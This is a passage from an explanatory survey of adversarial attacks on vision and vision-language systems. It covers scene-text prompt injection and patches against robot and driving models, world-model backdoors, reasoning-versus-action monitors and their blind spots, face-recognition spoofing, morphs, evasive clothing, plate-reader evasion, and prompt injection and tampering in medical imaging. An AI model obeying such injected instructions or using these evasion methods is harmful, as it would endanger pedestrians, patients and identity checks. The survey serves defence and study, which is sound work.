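An attacker may also want only to slow a machine's decisions. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a robot's surroundings that makes its model reason for longer than necessary. The delay is dangerous if a car waits for the model's answer before braking.

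### Patterns that people cannot read

Conventional adversarial patterns can also work on these models. Burbano and colleagues tested a patch on the landing task. It succeeded only 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They ran this test on a third model, LLaVA, so the results don't show that text attacks generally succeed more often than patches.

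Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, had more success with patches. In the CARLA driving simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard and tested the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. A patch made for one model kept 73–91% of its effectiveness on another. Transferred patches produced the attacker's intended output in 64.7–79.4% of frames during the critical part of the approach, so waiting for a second frame would often not help.

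Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to similar image encoders in Dolphins and LeapVAD. But OmniDrive uses a different encoder and was almost as vulnerable to transferred patches, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.82 for Dolphins on a scale where 1 means the patches lost none of their effect. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an unusual encoder will protect its cars.

Other attacks transferred less reliably. Chang and colleagues added faint noise to images for an image-editing agent. The attack worked in up to 94% of cases on the model they had designed it for, but in at most 14% on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) made slight changes to driving videos that people should not notice. On one dataset, this changed Qwen2.5-VL's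 scene descriptions in 84.2% of cases and Dolphins' in 46.2%. The attacker needs access to the video feed, and a changed description does not necessarily lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes camouflage textures that someone could physically produce. The textures target a model's internal image features instead of one particular answer, and caused different models to give wrong driving commands under different user instructions.

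### Attacks on the written reasoning

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the text input of two Alpamayo models but left the camera images unchanged. The attacker could change capital letters, scramble words or add spelling errors, but could not change the meaning. Faulty speech recognition could cause similar errors by accident.

In tests on recorded scenes, the researchers tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text per scene and counted a success if any of them worked. The corrupted text substantially changed the overall reasoning in 83.6% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 42.2% for Alpamayo 1.5. It added more than a metre of average path error in 33.6% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5.

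In closed-loop simulation, the attack made one random corruption to the text at each step, without searching for the most effective one. The car's path still deviated significantly in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5, probably because small errors accumulate. Over 50 drives, Alpamayo 1 had about three or four more collisions with the attack than without it.

Changes in the written reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the car's path, and either could change while the other stayed much the same. Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect on either. This suggests that a model trained for driving may be less likely to follow written instructions than a general-purpose planner, but the researchers did not test signs in the camera's view.

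### Backdoors in models that predict and act

Some robots and cars use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each possible action. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a backdoor in such a system can distort the predicted future as well as the action. The machine may then store the result as normal experience, which can strengthen the backdoor in later training.

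A poisoned world model can also generate false training examples for other models. Developers who train on generated scenes should therefore keep provenance records for those scenes as well as for real recordings. Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe a backdoor in which a faint reflection makes a driving model give long, slow answers. A test that checks only whether answers are correct could miss this backdoor.

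### How well the safeguards work

| Safeguard | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that says to ignore scene text | 27.0% (GPT-4o), 29.4% (Gemini) | 6.7%, 0.3% | No |
| Second check by the same model | 27.0%, 29.4% | 4.1%, 2.9% | No |
| Masking all text in the image | 27.0%, 29.4% | 0%, 0% | No |
| Separate steps to read and judge scene text | 7.8% (GPT-4o, image editing) | 1.1% | No |
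| Correcting the written instruction | 83.6% (Alpamayo 1 reasoning) | 42.8% | No |

The first three rows come from Samarakoon and colleagues, the fourth from Chang and colleagues, and the last from Teymoorianfard and colleagues. The attacks differ between rows, so the results cannot be used to rank the safeguards.

#### Separating scene text from instructions

Masking text worked perfectly on the sorting task because the robot didn't need to read anything. But a car needs to read road signs, and a hospital robot may need to read medicine labels. Chang and colleagues found that filtering out all visual instructions also removed every helpful warning.

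Their own defence uses three model calls. The first lists all text and symbols in the scene, the second classifies them as helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, misleading text succeeded in an average of 2.46% of cases across seven models and two tasks, while most models followed more than 95% of helpful cues. Without it, many models ignored both helpful and misleading text. For instance, GPT-5 followed only 3.7% of helpful cues.

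The judging step is a weak point because if it wrongly classifies an attacker's sign as helpful, the system drops the user's instruction and follows the sign alone. Text that falsely reported the task as complete remained a threat, because the first call copies it into the second call's input. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both steps, but they didn't test an attack designed to do so. Three calls in sequence may also be too slow for driving.

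A safer rule would let unverified text make a vehicle more cautious but never less cautious. A sign could then stop a car but not send it through a crossing with pedestrians on it. Attackers could still use signs to block the car, as they already do with traffic cones.

#### Cleaning the input

Teymoorianfard and colleagues used fixed rules to correct spelling, spacing and capital letters before the text reached the model. This roughly halved the success of attacks on the reasoning and added almost no delay, but it does not stop attacks that use signs or patches.

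Chang and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success rate of attacks using faint image noise from 94.2% to 3.6%. Noise designed to survive compression succeeded 8.0% of the time. This was only a partial adaptive test, and compression did much worse against informed attackers in the earlier tests on web-shop agents. Compression also leaves large printed words readable. *Repeat-After-Me* tested lower image resolution, a prompt to treat images as data, and separate text extraction. None of these defences brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models, and the attacks were not adapted to them.

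#### Comparing the reasoning with the action

A monitor could raise an alarm when a model's explanation and movement disagree, but the results from Alpamayo suggest that this would be unreliable. Corrupted text can change the explanation but not the path, which would cause false alarms, or change the path but barely change the explanation, which the monitor might miss. In a CHAI attack, the model cites the sign as its reason and then follows it, so the explanation and movement agree and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

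Checking whether the explanation relies on scene text at all may be more useful. In the sorting experiment, this check would have flagged nearly every successful attack. On a road, it would also flag explanations that rely on ordinary signs, and nobody has measured how well it works as a defence.

#### An independent planner with a veto

A separate system can block unsafe actions regardless of what caused the model to produce them. In the robotic-car test, a distance sensor that could apply the brakes itself might have prevented the collision. The closest measured evidence comes from a simulation by Wong and colleagues, in which GPS rules and conventional controllers stopped patches from steering cars out of their lanes. The simulation did not include vision-language models or attacks adapted to those rules.

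The veto is only useful if the second system fails for different reasons than the main model. Suppose a sign fools the main model 88% of the time. If an independent sensor misses the obstacle 5% of the time, both fail in 4.4% of cases. If the checker is instead a similar model that fails in 80% of the cases where the main model does, both fail in about 70%. Liu and colleagues warn of the same problem when a world model acts as the safety checker, because a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look safe.

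A controller that checks only hardware limits would let a vehicle drive smoothly into a pedestrian's path, so it also needs its own information about obstacles and free space. Even then, it cannot catch every attack. A drone can follow the wrong car without breaking any safety rule, so for such tasks a person or a second source has to confirm the target.

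## Face recognition, surveillance cameras and number-plate readers

Cameras also identify people and vehicles at passport gates, in banking apps, on streets and at toll roads. The person in view may be an attacker trying to pass an identity check as someone else, or someone who doesn't want strangers to track them and tries to avoid being recognised at all. These goals lead to different attacks and need different safeguards.

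### How face matching works

Before it compares two faces, a recogniser finds each face and locates five landmarks, including the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. A neural network then converts the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. Training moves embeddings of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. The software compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

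*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score *s* is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The software reports a match if *s* exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more genuine pairs, for instance when the person has aged between the two photographs.

A face-matching threshold is valid only for the network and the method of preparing photographs it was set for. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) set thresholds for four research networks so that 1% of pairs of different people would match. The thresholds ranged from 0.179 to 0.467, so a score of 0.3 counts as a match on some networks but not others.

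An identity check compares a face with one stored photograph, but a search compares it with every photograph in a database. If 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people match by mistake, a search of a million photographs returns about 100 wrong people. Searches therefore need much stricter thresholds, and a person should review the results.

The risk rises further when a fraudster resembles the owner of a stolen document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* covers the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a series of tests by the US Department of Homeland Security. In the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between demographically similar people as between randomly chosen ones. A fraudster with several stolen documents will pick the one whose photo looks most like them, so an average false-match rate understates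 the danger.

### Photographs, screens and masks

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. Better matching does not help, because a good photograph of the right person should match. *Challenges in Biometrics* (Schuckers, 2026) therefore separates deciding whether the face matches the stored one from deciding whether it comes from a live person.

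Liveness detection makes the second decision. Passive systems analyse the picture for signs of a fake, such as paper texture, screen reflections or a lack of depth. Active systems also ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. Two error rates describe the result:

- Attacks accepted: the share of fakes that the system takes for live people. Standards call this the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER).
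- Genuine users refused: the share of live people whom the system takes for fakes. Standards call this the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER).

Suppose a bank runs 1,000,000 face-recognition checks, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks and 999,000 are genuine. A system that misses 5% of attacks and refuses 1% of genuine users lets 50 attacks through and turns away 9,990 genuine users. Attacks account for 950 of its 10,940 rejections, or less than 9%, so staff should not treat a rejection as proof of fraud.

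RIVR tested 18 liveness systems in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives error rates for some of the best. The table applies these rates to the same million checks.

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused | Attacks let through | People turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 17 | Under 4,995 |
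| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 47,952 |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 60,000 |

Most of the other systems did worse. Only one of the 12 passive systems stayed within the test's limit on accepted attacks, compared with three of the six active ones. But the active systems take longer. A check took 23 seconds with Idemia's system and 2.3 seconds with Paravision's.

Even a system that stops all 300 attacks in a test could have a true error rate of 1%. Results also depend on the type of fake. The US company Aware announced that its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B of the test and its passive system every attack in class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. A buyer should ask how each system did in the classes missing from the announcement.

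Detectors have difficulty with fakes that were not in their training data. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) attributes this to training sets that cover too few kinds of attack, and provides a larger set with 14 physical and 40 digital attacks on 2,875 people. NIST tested 82 passive algorithms in 2023 and found that combining detectors can also help, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. But if a system requires every detector to approve a face, it will also refuse more genuine users.

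Matching a live face to an identity document proves little if the document is fake. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that RIVR also tested seven systems that check photographs of identity documents, and that none was robust.

### Injected video

An impostor can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which a virtual camera (software that imitates a physical camera) sends video to the identity check. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two versions. In one, the impostor plays a recorded or synthetic video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the impostor and software swaps in the victim's face in real time, so the impostor can respond to instructions such as "turn your head". The attack on a tax authority that cost over $77 million also used a virtual camera.

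Injected video has no paper texture or screen edge for a liveness detector to find. RIVR's liveness results come from presentation attacks, so a system that did well in those tests could still fail against injection. European rules treat injection as a separate threat. The standard ETSI TS 119 461 covers identity checks for trust services such as electronic signatures. It requires independent testing of injection detection under the specification CEN/TS 18099, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). A buyer should ask for the report from that testing as well as the liveness results.

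The main safeguard is attestation, which uses hardware to verify the source of the data. A phone's security chip can sign a statement that the app and operating system are unmodified, and a camera with its own key can sign each recording. The server then rejects video without a valid signature. Attestation does not stop someone from pointing an unmodified phone at a screen, so the system still needs liveness detection. Requiring attestation also excludes people with old phones, and most desktop web browsers cannot provide it. A company that accepts those users needs another way to verify them, such as an in-person check.

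*Selfie-Capture Dynamics* studies motion sensors as an extra signal for detecting attacks. A hand-held phone moves slightly during a selfie, while a phone on a stand barely moves and a desktop emulator may produce no motion data. The researchers used simplified stand-ins for attacks, which they say are not a full CEN/TS 18099 test. An attacker who controls the phone's software could probably also fake the motion data.

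### Merged passport photographs

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If one of them gets a passport with it, both may be able to use that passport. In 2018, activists obtained a German passport this way. According to the NIST guide *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), free apps can make morphs, and the most convincing morphs combine people of the same sex and similar age and race.

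The geometry of embeddings suggests why accurate recognisers accept morphs. Suppose the embeddings of two people have a similarity of *c*, and the morph's embedding lies halfway between them. Its similarity to each person is then

*s* = √((1 + *c*) / 2)

For two unrelated faces, *c* is about 0 and *s* is about 0.71, well above the research thresholds of 0.179 to 0.467. For two lookalikes with *c* = 0.3, *s* rises to 0.81. Real morphs are not exactly halfway between the two faces, but a threshold high enough to reject them would also reject many travellers whose photographs are several years old. NIST's tests show the same pattern, with leading recognisers becoming much more accurate over seven years but hardly more resistant to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026).

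Morph detection software works in one of two ways. Single-image detectors look for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the iris or nostrils. They work well on morphs made with programs covered in their training data, but often very poorly on others. Printing and scanning a morph can also remove the traces. Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a live picture taken at a border gate. Ngan and Grother report that the accuracy of differential detectors varies less between morphing methods.

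One of the leading differential detectors catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. If a passport office used it on 1,000,000 renewals, with a trusted earlier photograph for each, and 0.1% of the new photographs were morphs, it would catch 720 morphs, miss 280 and wrongly flag 9,990 applicants. If only 0.01% were morphs, it would catch 72 and wrongly flag about 10,000 applicants. Nobody knows the real share of morphs, because the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration checks.

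An office therefore has to match the detector's threshold to the number of cases its staff can investigate. NIST's *FATE MORPH* compares detectors at a stricter threshold, where they wrongly flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. That would reduce the false alarms in the example to about 3,000, but the detector would miss more morphs. Ngan and Grother suggest checking flagged photographs for traces of blending and comparing scars, moles and ears with earlier pictures. If doubts remain, staff can ask the applicant to come in for a new photograph.

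Supervised capture keeps morphed photos out of new passports. An official or certified photographer takes the picture and sends it directly to the passport office, so the applicant cannot alter it. Where that is impractical, an unattended photo booth can encrypt and send the picture, but it needs liveness detection to detect someone holding up a morph on a tablet. Travellers will still present older passports with morphed photos at border gates for years.

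### Patterns worn on the face or body

Printed spectacle frames, make-up and stickers can also mislead face recognition. At a staffed gate, an officer can ask the traveller to remove glasses or a hat and try again. A remote check can require an uncovered face, but nobody is there to notice unusual make-up. Supervised capture is therefore the main safeguard against these attacks too.

Street surveillance usually has no such moment. Many systems first run a person detector and analyse only the people it finds, so clothing that fools the detector also hides the wearer from every later step. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five clothing patterns on simulated people in varied poses. The table shows how often selected detectors missed the wearer. The researchers optimised all five patterns against Faster R-CNN, so the columns for other detectors show transfer attacks.

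| Pattern | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvYOLO | 2.7% | 3.8% | 47.8% | 0.1% |
| AdvTexture | 12.1% | 12.1% | 39.4% | 12.2% |
| AdvCamou | 3.6% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 0.1% |
| UV-Attack | 43.3% | 11.9% | 37.0% | 5.1% |
| VFACamou | 93.0% | 40.3% | 66.1% | 56.3% |

The four older patterns mostly failed on YOLOv9, the newest detector in the table. The new pattern hid the wearer from it more than half the time, but optimising the pattern against YOLOv8 instead reduced that rate to 13.6%. The wearer must choose a pattern before knowing which detector a camera uses, and the operator can change the detector later. YOLOv8 missed more wearers than the older YOLOv3 in all but one row, so a newer detector is not always harder to evade.

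In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage from small tiles, so that part of the pattern still works when a fold or an object hides the rest. In images that combined a computer-generated person with photographs of streets, the camouflage hid the wearer from ten detectors, including YOLO26, in 86.2% of cases on average. The team also made real clothes and reports that they worked at various distances and angles.

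Distance affects the attack because it changes the size of the pattern in the image. Yan and colleagues trained their pattern on people of several sizes, and without this step the success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 93.0% to 59.0%. They also trained it for cameras that look down at angles of 2° to 18°. A camera 4 metres above the wearer's chest looks down at more than 18° once the wearer is within about 12 metres. An operator testing a detector should therefore include steep views at close range.

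Lighting can make digital tests of patches that fool detectors misleading. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) tested a patch under real coloured light and on digitally recoloured images. In one comparison, the detector scored 0.40 under real light but only 0.14 on the recoloured image, where 1 is perfect detection. The digital test therefore made the patch look much more effective than it was. Under some colours of real light, the patch did not work at all.

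Hiding from several cameras is harder than hiding from one. If clothing hides a person from each of five cameras 56% of the time, and the cameras fail independently, it hides them from all five 6% of the time. At 93% per camera, it hides them from all five 70% of the time. Cameras that run the same detector tend to fail together, so the real chance of staying hidden is probably higher than these figures. Cameras with different detectors and viewing angles are less likely to fail together.

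Adding thermal cameras does not fully prevent evasion. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes that evaded several detectors using both ordinary and thermal images. The tests covered groups of two to four volunteers, distances of 2 to 15 metres and all viewing angles.

The patch certificates described earlier cover only one small square, so they do not protect against a whole patterned outfit. Operators can instead train their detectors on images of patterned clothing and add a motion detector, which responds to moving objects whether or not they look like people. A guard who watches the recording can still see a person wearing evasive clothing, so the clothing threatens automatic alerts more than later investigations.

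### Number-plate readers

A plate reader finds the plate in an image, reads its characters and compares them with a list, such as one of stolen cars or unpaid tolls. Drivers can defeat it with a tinted cover, a reflective spray or tape that turns one character into another. A cloned plate, copied from a similar car, works even against a reader that makes no mistakes, because it shows the other car's real number.

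Operators of number-plate readers can detect cloned plates and misreadings by checking for contradictory records. If two readers 100 km apart record the same plate within 20 minutes, the car would have to average at least 300 km/h, so one plate is probably a clone or one reading is wrong. Comparing the car's make and colour with those registered to the plate catches other clones, but not those fitted to cars of the same make and colour.

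Laws on obscured plates can apply to patterns aimed only at cameras. Florida law prohibits any coating or material that makes a plate harder to read or record, and since October 2025 a knowing violation has been a crime. An adversarial pattern that leaves a plate readable to people but not to cameras would probably break this law. Motorists therefore have fewer legal ways to avoid cameras than pedestrians do where face coverings are allowed.

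If a number-plate reader gets each character right 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent, it reads a seven-character plate correctly 96.6% of the time. With 100,000 vehicles a day, it misreads about 3,400 plates a day. Few of these misreads will match a listed plate, but each one that does can lead the police to stop an innocent driver.

A correct plate reading can cause the same harm. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered a woman and four girls out of their car at gunpoint after an alert from a plate reader. The listed vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. The city later agreed to pay $1.9 million. Before a stop, officers should compare the photograph with the listed number, state and type of vehicle, and check that the entry is current.

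The cameras can be a larger weakness than the recognition software. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of flaws in Motorola's Vigilant plate readers, including hard-coded passwords and missing encryption. In January 2025, the security researcher Matt Brown showed that some misconfigured Motorola readers were streaming video and vehicle data openly on the internet. Anyone who found such a stream could track passing cars without attacking the recognition software. Operators should keep the cameras off the public internet, give each one its own password, install updates and log every search. Keeping records for less time also reduces the damage from a leak.

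### Whether cloaked photographs still protect people

Image cloaking adds faint adversarial changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. If a company collects the photograph for a face-search engine, the changes should give it a misleading embedding, so that an unaltered picture of the same person does not match it. The best-known tool, Fawkes, appeared in 2020 and had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, followed in 2021.

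Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking photos fails because of timing. Users must choose the changes before posting and cannot alter copies that a company has already collected, but the company can choose its recogniser later. A cloak therefore fails if the company obtains even one recogniser that resists it while the person's face is still recognisable.

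They tested the argument on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary recogniser misidentified cloaked users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. The team then ran the public cloaking tools on photographs of half the celebrities and retrained the recogniser to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. After retraining, its error rate was no higher for cloaked users than for anyone else.

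Companies could also wait for a recogniser that the cloaks did not fool. The 2021 version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the recogniser it targeted but failed against MagFace, which had been published about a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed against a model the team had adapted from CLIP, OpenAI's general image model. Switching to a better cloak did little to protect people who had already posted photographs. When half of a user's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the recogniser that the new version targeted had an error rate of only 6%. A single uncloaked photograph online also greatly weakened the protection.

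A company that waits for a better recogniser also does not have to retrain on cloaked photographs. When it switches, it only has to compute new embeddings for its collection, which any change of recogniser requires.

Newer cloaks also look stronger in research papers than they are in use. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods. For the methods published after 2021, none of the evaluations they could check aligned the face as real recognisers do. Most tests instead shrank the whole photograph or cropped a box around the face. The team scored cloaked photographs with and without alignment and measured how many no longer matched the original.

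| Cloak | Older recognisers, usual test | Older recognisers, with alignment | Newer recognisers, usual test | Newer recognisers, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Same, designed for alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack that concentrates changes where they matter most | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, designed for alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

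Most of the loss occurs because alignment samples the pixels at different positions and a different scale, which disrupts a pattern made for a different pixel grid. There was a similar gap with commercial services. The standard attack protected 72% of photographs in the usual test, but only 13.1% on Face++ and 8% on Amazon Rekognition.

The last row shows that a cloak can work against recognisers it was not built for. But Parlayıcı and colleagues did not retrain any recogniser on cloaked photographs, so their results do not address the objection from 2021. Companies may also try to restore the original photographs. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) trains its cloak against a model that attempts this, which helps against the restoration methods it tested but cannot protect against every later one. A cloak may delay a match, but people should not rely on it to post photographs they would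 otherwise keep private.

### Protection from tracking or evasion of lawful control

Supporters of cloaking and evasive clothing see them as a form of refusal. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops cloaks that look like photo filters, places such tools in a long history of obfuscation by marginalised groups. On this view, a tool that does not always prevent a match can still be worthwhile if it delays identification, gives its user deniability or expresses a protest.

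Police and border agencies have the opposite concern, because clothing that hides a journalist from a camera also hides a burglar. The technique works whatever the wearer's purpose, and Yan and colleagues designed their pattern to shield soldiers from drones. At a passport gate, the agency has a clear reason to require an uncovered face and can send anyone who refuses to an officer. A street camera, by contrast, films everyone who passes, and most of them are not suspected of anything and have no practical way to opt out.

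Some opponents of surveillance reject the tools designed to evade it. Real Life's *Now You See It* argues that anti-surveillance make-up has never worked and distracts people from organised action against face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also favour legislation, which can restrict how companies use photographs they already hold.

Cloaking can attract attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, and they warn that police might target the people who post them. Their test used similar numbers of cloaked and ordinary photographs. If only 1 photograph in 10,000 were cloaked, a detector with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 20 ordinary photographs for each cloaked one it found. A flag would therefore be weak evidence of cloaking, and it would not show why someone had cloaked a photograph.

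## Medical images

Hospitals use vision models to look for tumours, collapsed lungs and eye disease. The most likely attackers are an employee, a clinic that inflates its bills, or an intruder in the hospital network. They can alter the image file directly, so an attack does not have to survive printing or a change of camera angle. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that most successful diagnostic models published by then started from the same few public networks, which makes transfer attacks easier.

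### From the scanner to the report

A technician runs the scanner from a workstation. Someone who controls that workstation can alter a scan before any other copy exists, or attach it to the wrong patient. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) report in *CT-GAN* that in 2018 US authorities disclosed easily exploited flaws in Philips CT scanners, and that hospitals rarely update scanner software.

The workstation sends the scan to an image archive, called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Mirsky and colleagues found 842 archive servers exposed to the internet. With one hospital's permission, they also installed a small device between a CT scanner and the archive in 30 seconds and used it to intercept a test scan of a dummy. The network carried two readable copies of the scan, one of them over a connection that should have encrypted it. Within ten minutes, the team had also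 captured the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

Before a model analyses a scan, other software crops it, rescales it and adjusts its brightness range. The model may still receive details that the doctor cannot see. A CT scan stores thousands of brightness values, but many screens show only 256 levels at once. If a display setting for lungs spreads 1,500 stored values over those 256 levels, each level covers about six values. Changing a pixel's stored value by three then shifts its displayed brightness by one level at most, which nobody would notice, but a model that uses the stored values receives the full change.

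The model may run in the hospital or on an outside provider's servers. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that a malicious browser extension could change a request on its way to the provider. An attacker can also delete a finding from the written report. This requires no machine learning, but the intact scan remains as evidence.

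### Fraud, false tumours and generated X-rays

Finlayson and colleagues argued mainly from financial incentives. They cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. US insurers often require a specific test before they pay for a diagnosis. If software began to read those tests, a clinic could profit by altering images until the software gave the diagnosis the clinic wanted to bill for. The team attacked its own classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, and succeeded both with and without knowledge of the models' internals.

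A year later, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) presented the argument to a wider readership. But in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) conceded that attacks on images were still hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used vision software to approve claims. The closest existing practice was providers trying different combinations of billing codes to see which paid more.

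Also in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues showed that an attacker could deceive doctors as well as software. Their program cuts a small block out of a CT scan of the lungs, and a neural network redraws the block with or without a tumour. Three radiologists examined 70 tampered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. After the team told them about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. The warning probably helped less with removed tumours because no tumour was left to inspect. A lung-screening model misdiagnosed every tampered scan.

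Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks, but general-purpose image generators can now produce convincing X-rays from a written description. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a test with 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of which were generated. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed generated images before they were warned. Once warned, they classified 75% of the images correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the lead researcher as saying that such images could be used in insurance claims and lawsuits, or by people with Munchausen syndrome, who feign illness.

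*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which four radiologists were asked to tell 320 real chest X-rays from 1,280 generated ones. The radiologists identified 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a real, healthy X-ray. A fraudster with a healthy X-ray could add disease to it in the same way. The radiologists also judged 7.6% of the real X-rays to be fake.

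### Instructions hidden in images

A vision-language model may follow instructions written in a medical image, much as a robot may follow a printed note. Clusmann and colleagues used images of 18 patients with clearly visible, confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image or in an image shown before it. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed many more cancers than they did without the instruction.

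| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3, faint text reduced the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14%. That is lower than its miss rate with no attack, which suggests that results from 18 patients can vary widely. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not reliably help. A prompt that demanded ethical behaviour cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%, but failed on the other models. Even without an attack, these models missed too many obvious cancers to diagnose patients on their own.

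*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 100 short videos of operations and bowel examinations by adding false status labels, such as a notice that the software had detected no bleeding. A label shown throughout the video cut accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of four models, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 65% to 39% when the label appeared only in the last frame, typically one of about 750.

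Added text can also cause false alarms. On ten videos without bleeding, a label that reported bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Attackers can also disguise the text as an equipment readout, which reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's detection of real bleeding from 80% to 50%, as much as the obvious label did. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that surgeons watching the screen are not a sufficient safeguard.

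The classifiers in these tests date from 2018 and the other models from 2024 and 2025. The models in the surgical study are not approved for clinical use. None of these results gives an error rate for the diagnostic software a hospital might buy today, so the hospital should ask the vendor for attack tests on the exact version it will run.

### Tampered training data and reference libraries

Medical training sets are often small, so a few files can make up a large share of the data. The public collection that Mirsky and colleagues used contains 888 CT scans, so 1% of it is about nine scans. Whether nine poisoned scans would be enough to create a backdoor depends on the trigger and the training procedure. Developers often take labels from old radiology reports, so a person who can edit reports may be able to poison a model without altering a scan. Hospitals that train a shared model without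 pooling their scans (federated learning) cannot inspect each other's files.

Some medical models look up similar cases in a reference library before they answer. An attacker who adds tampered cases to the library can influence the answers without retraining the model. In a case study in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), optimising the tampered images raised the share of queries for which they appeared among the five closest matches from 0.01% to 5%. The attacker did not need to know the queries in advance. A retrieved case does not always change the diagnosis, but the attack manipulated diagnoses more effectively than earlier methods across five datasets and five models. If a hospital has recorded where each case came from, it can delete a bad case from the library much more easily than it can remove the case's influence from a trained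 model.

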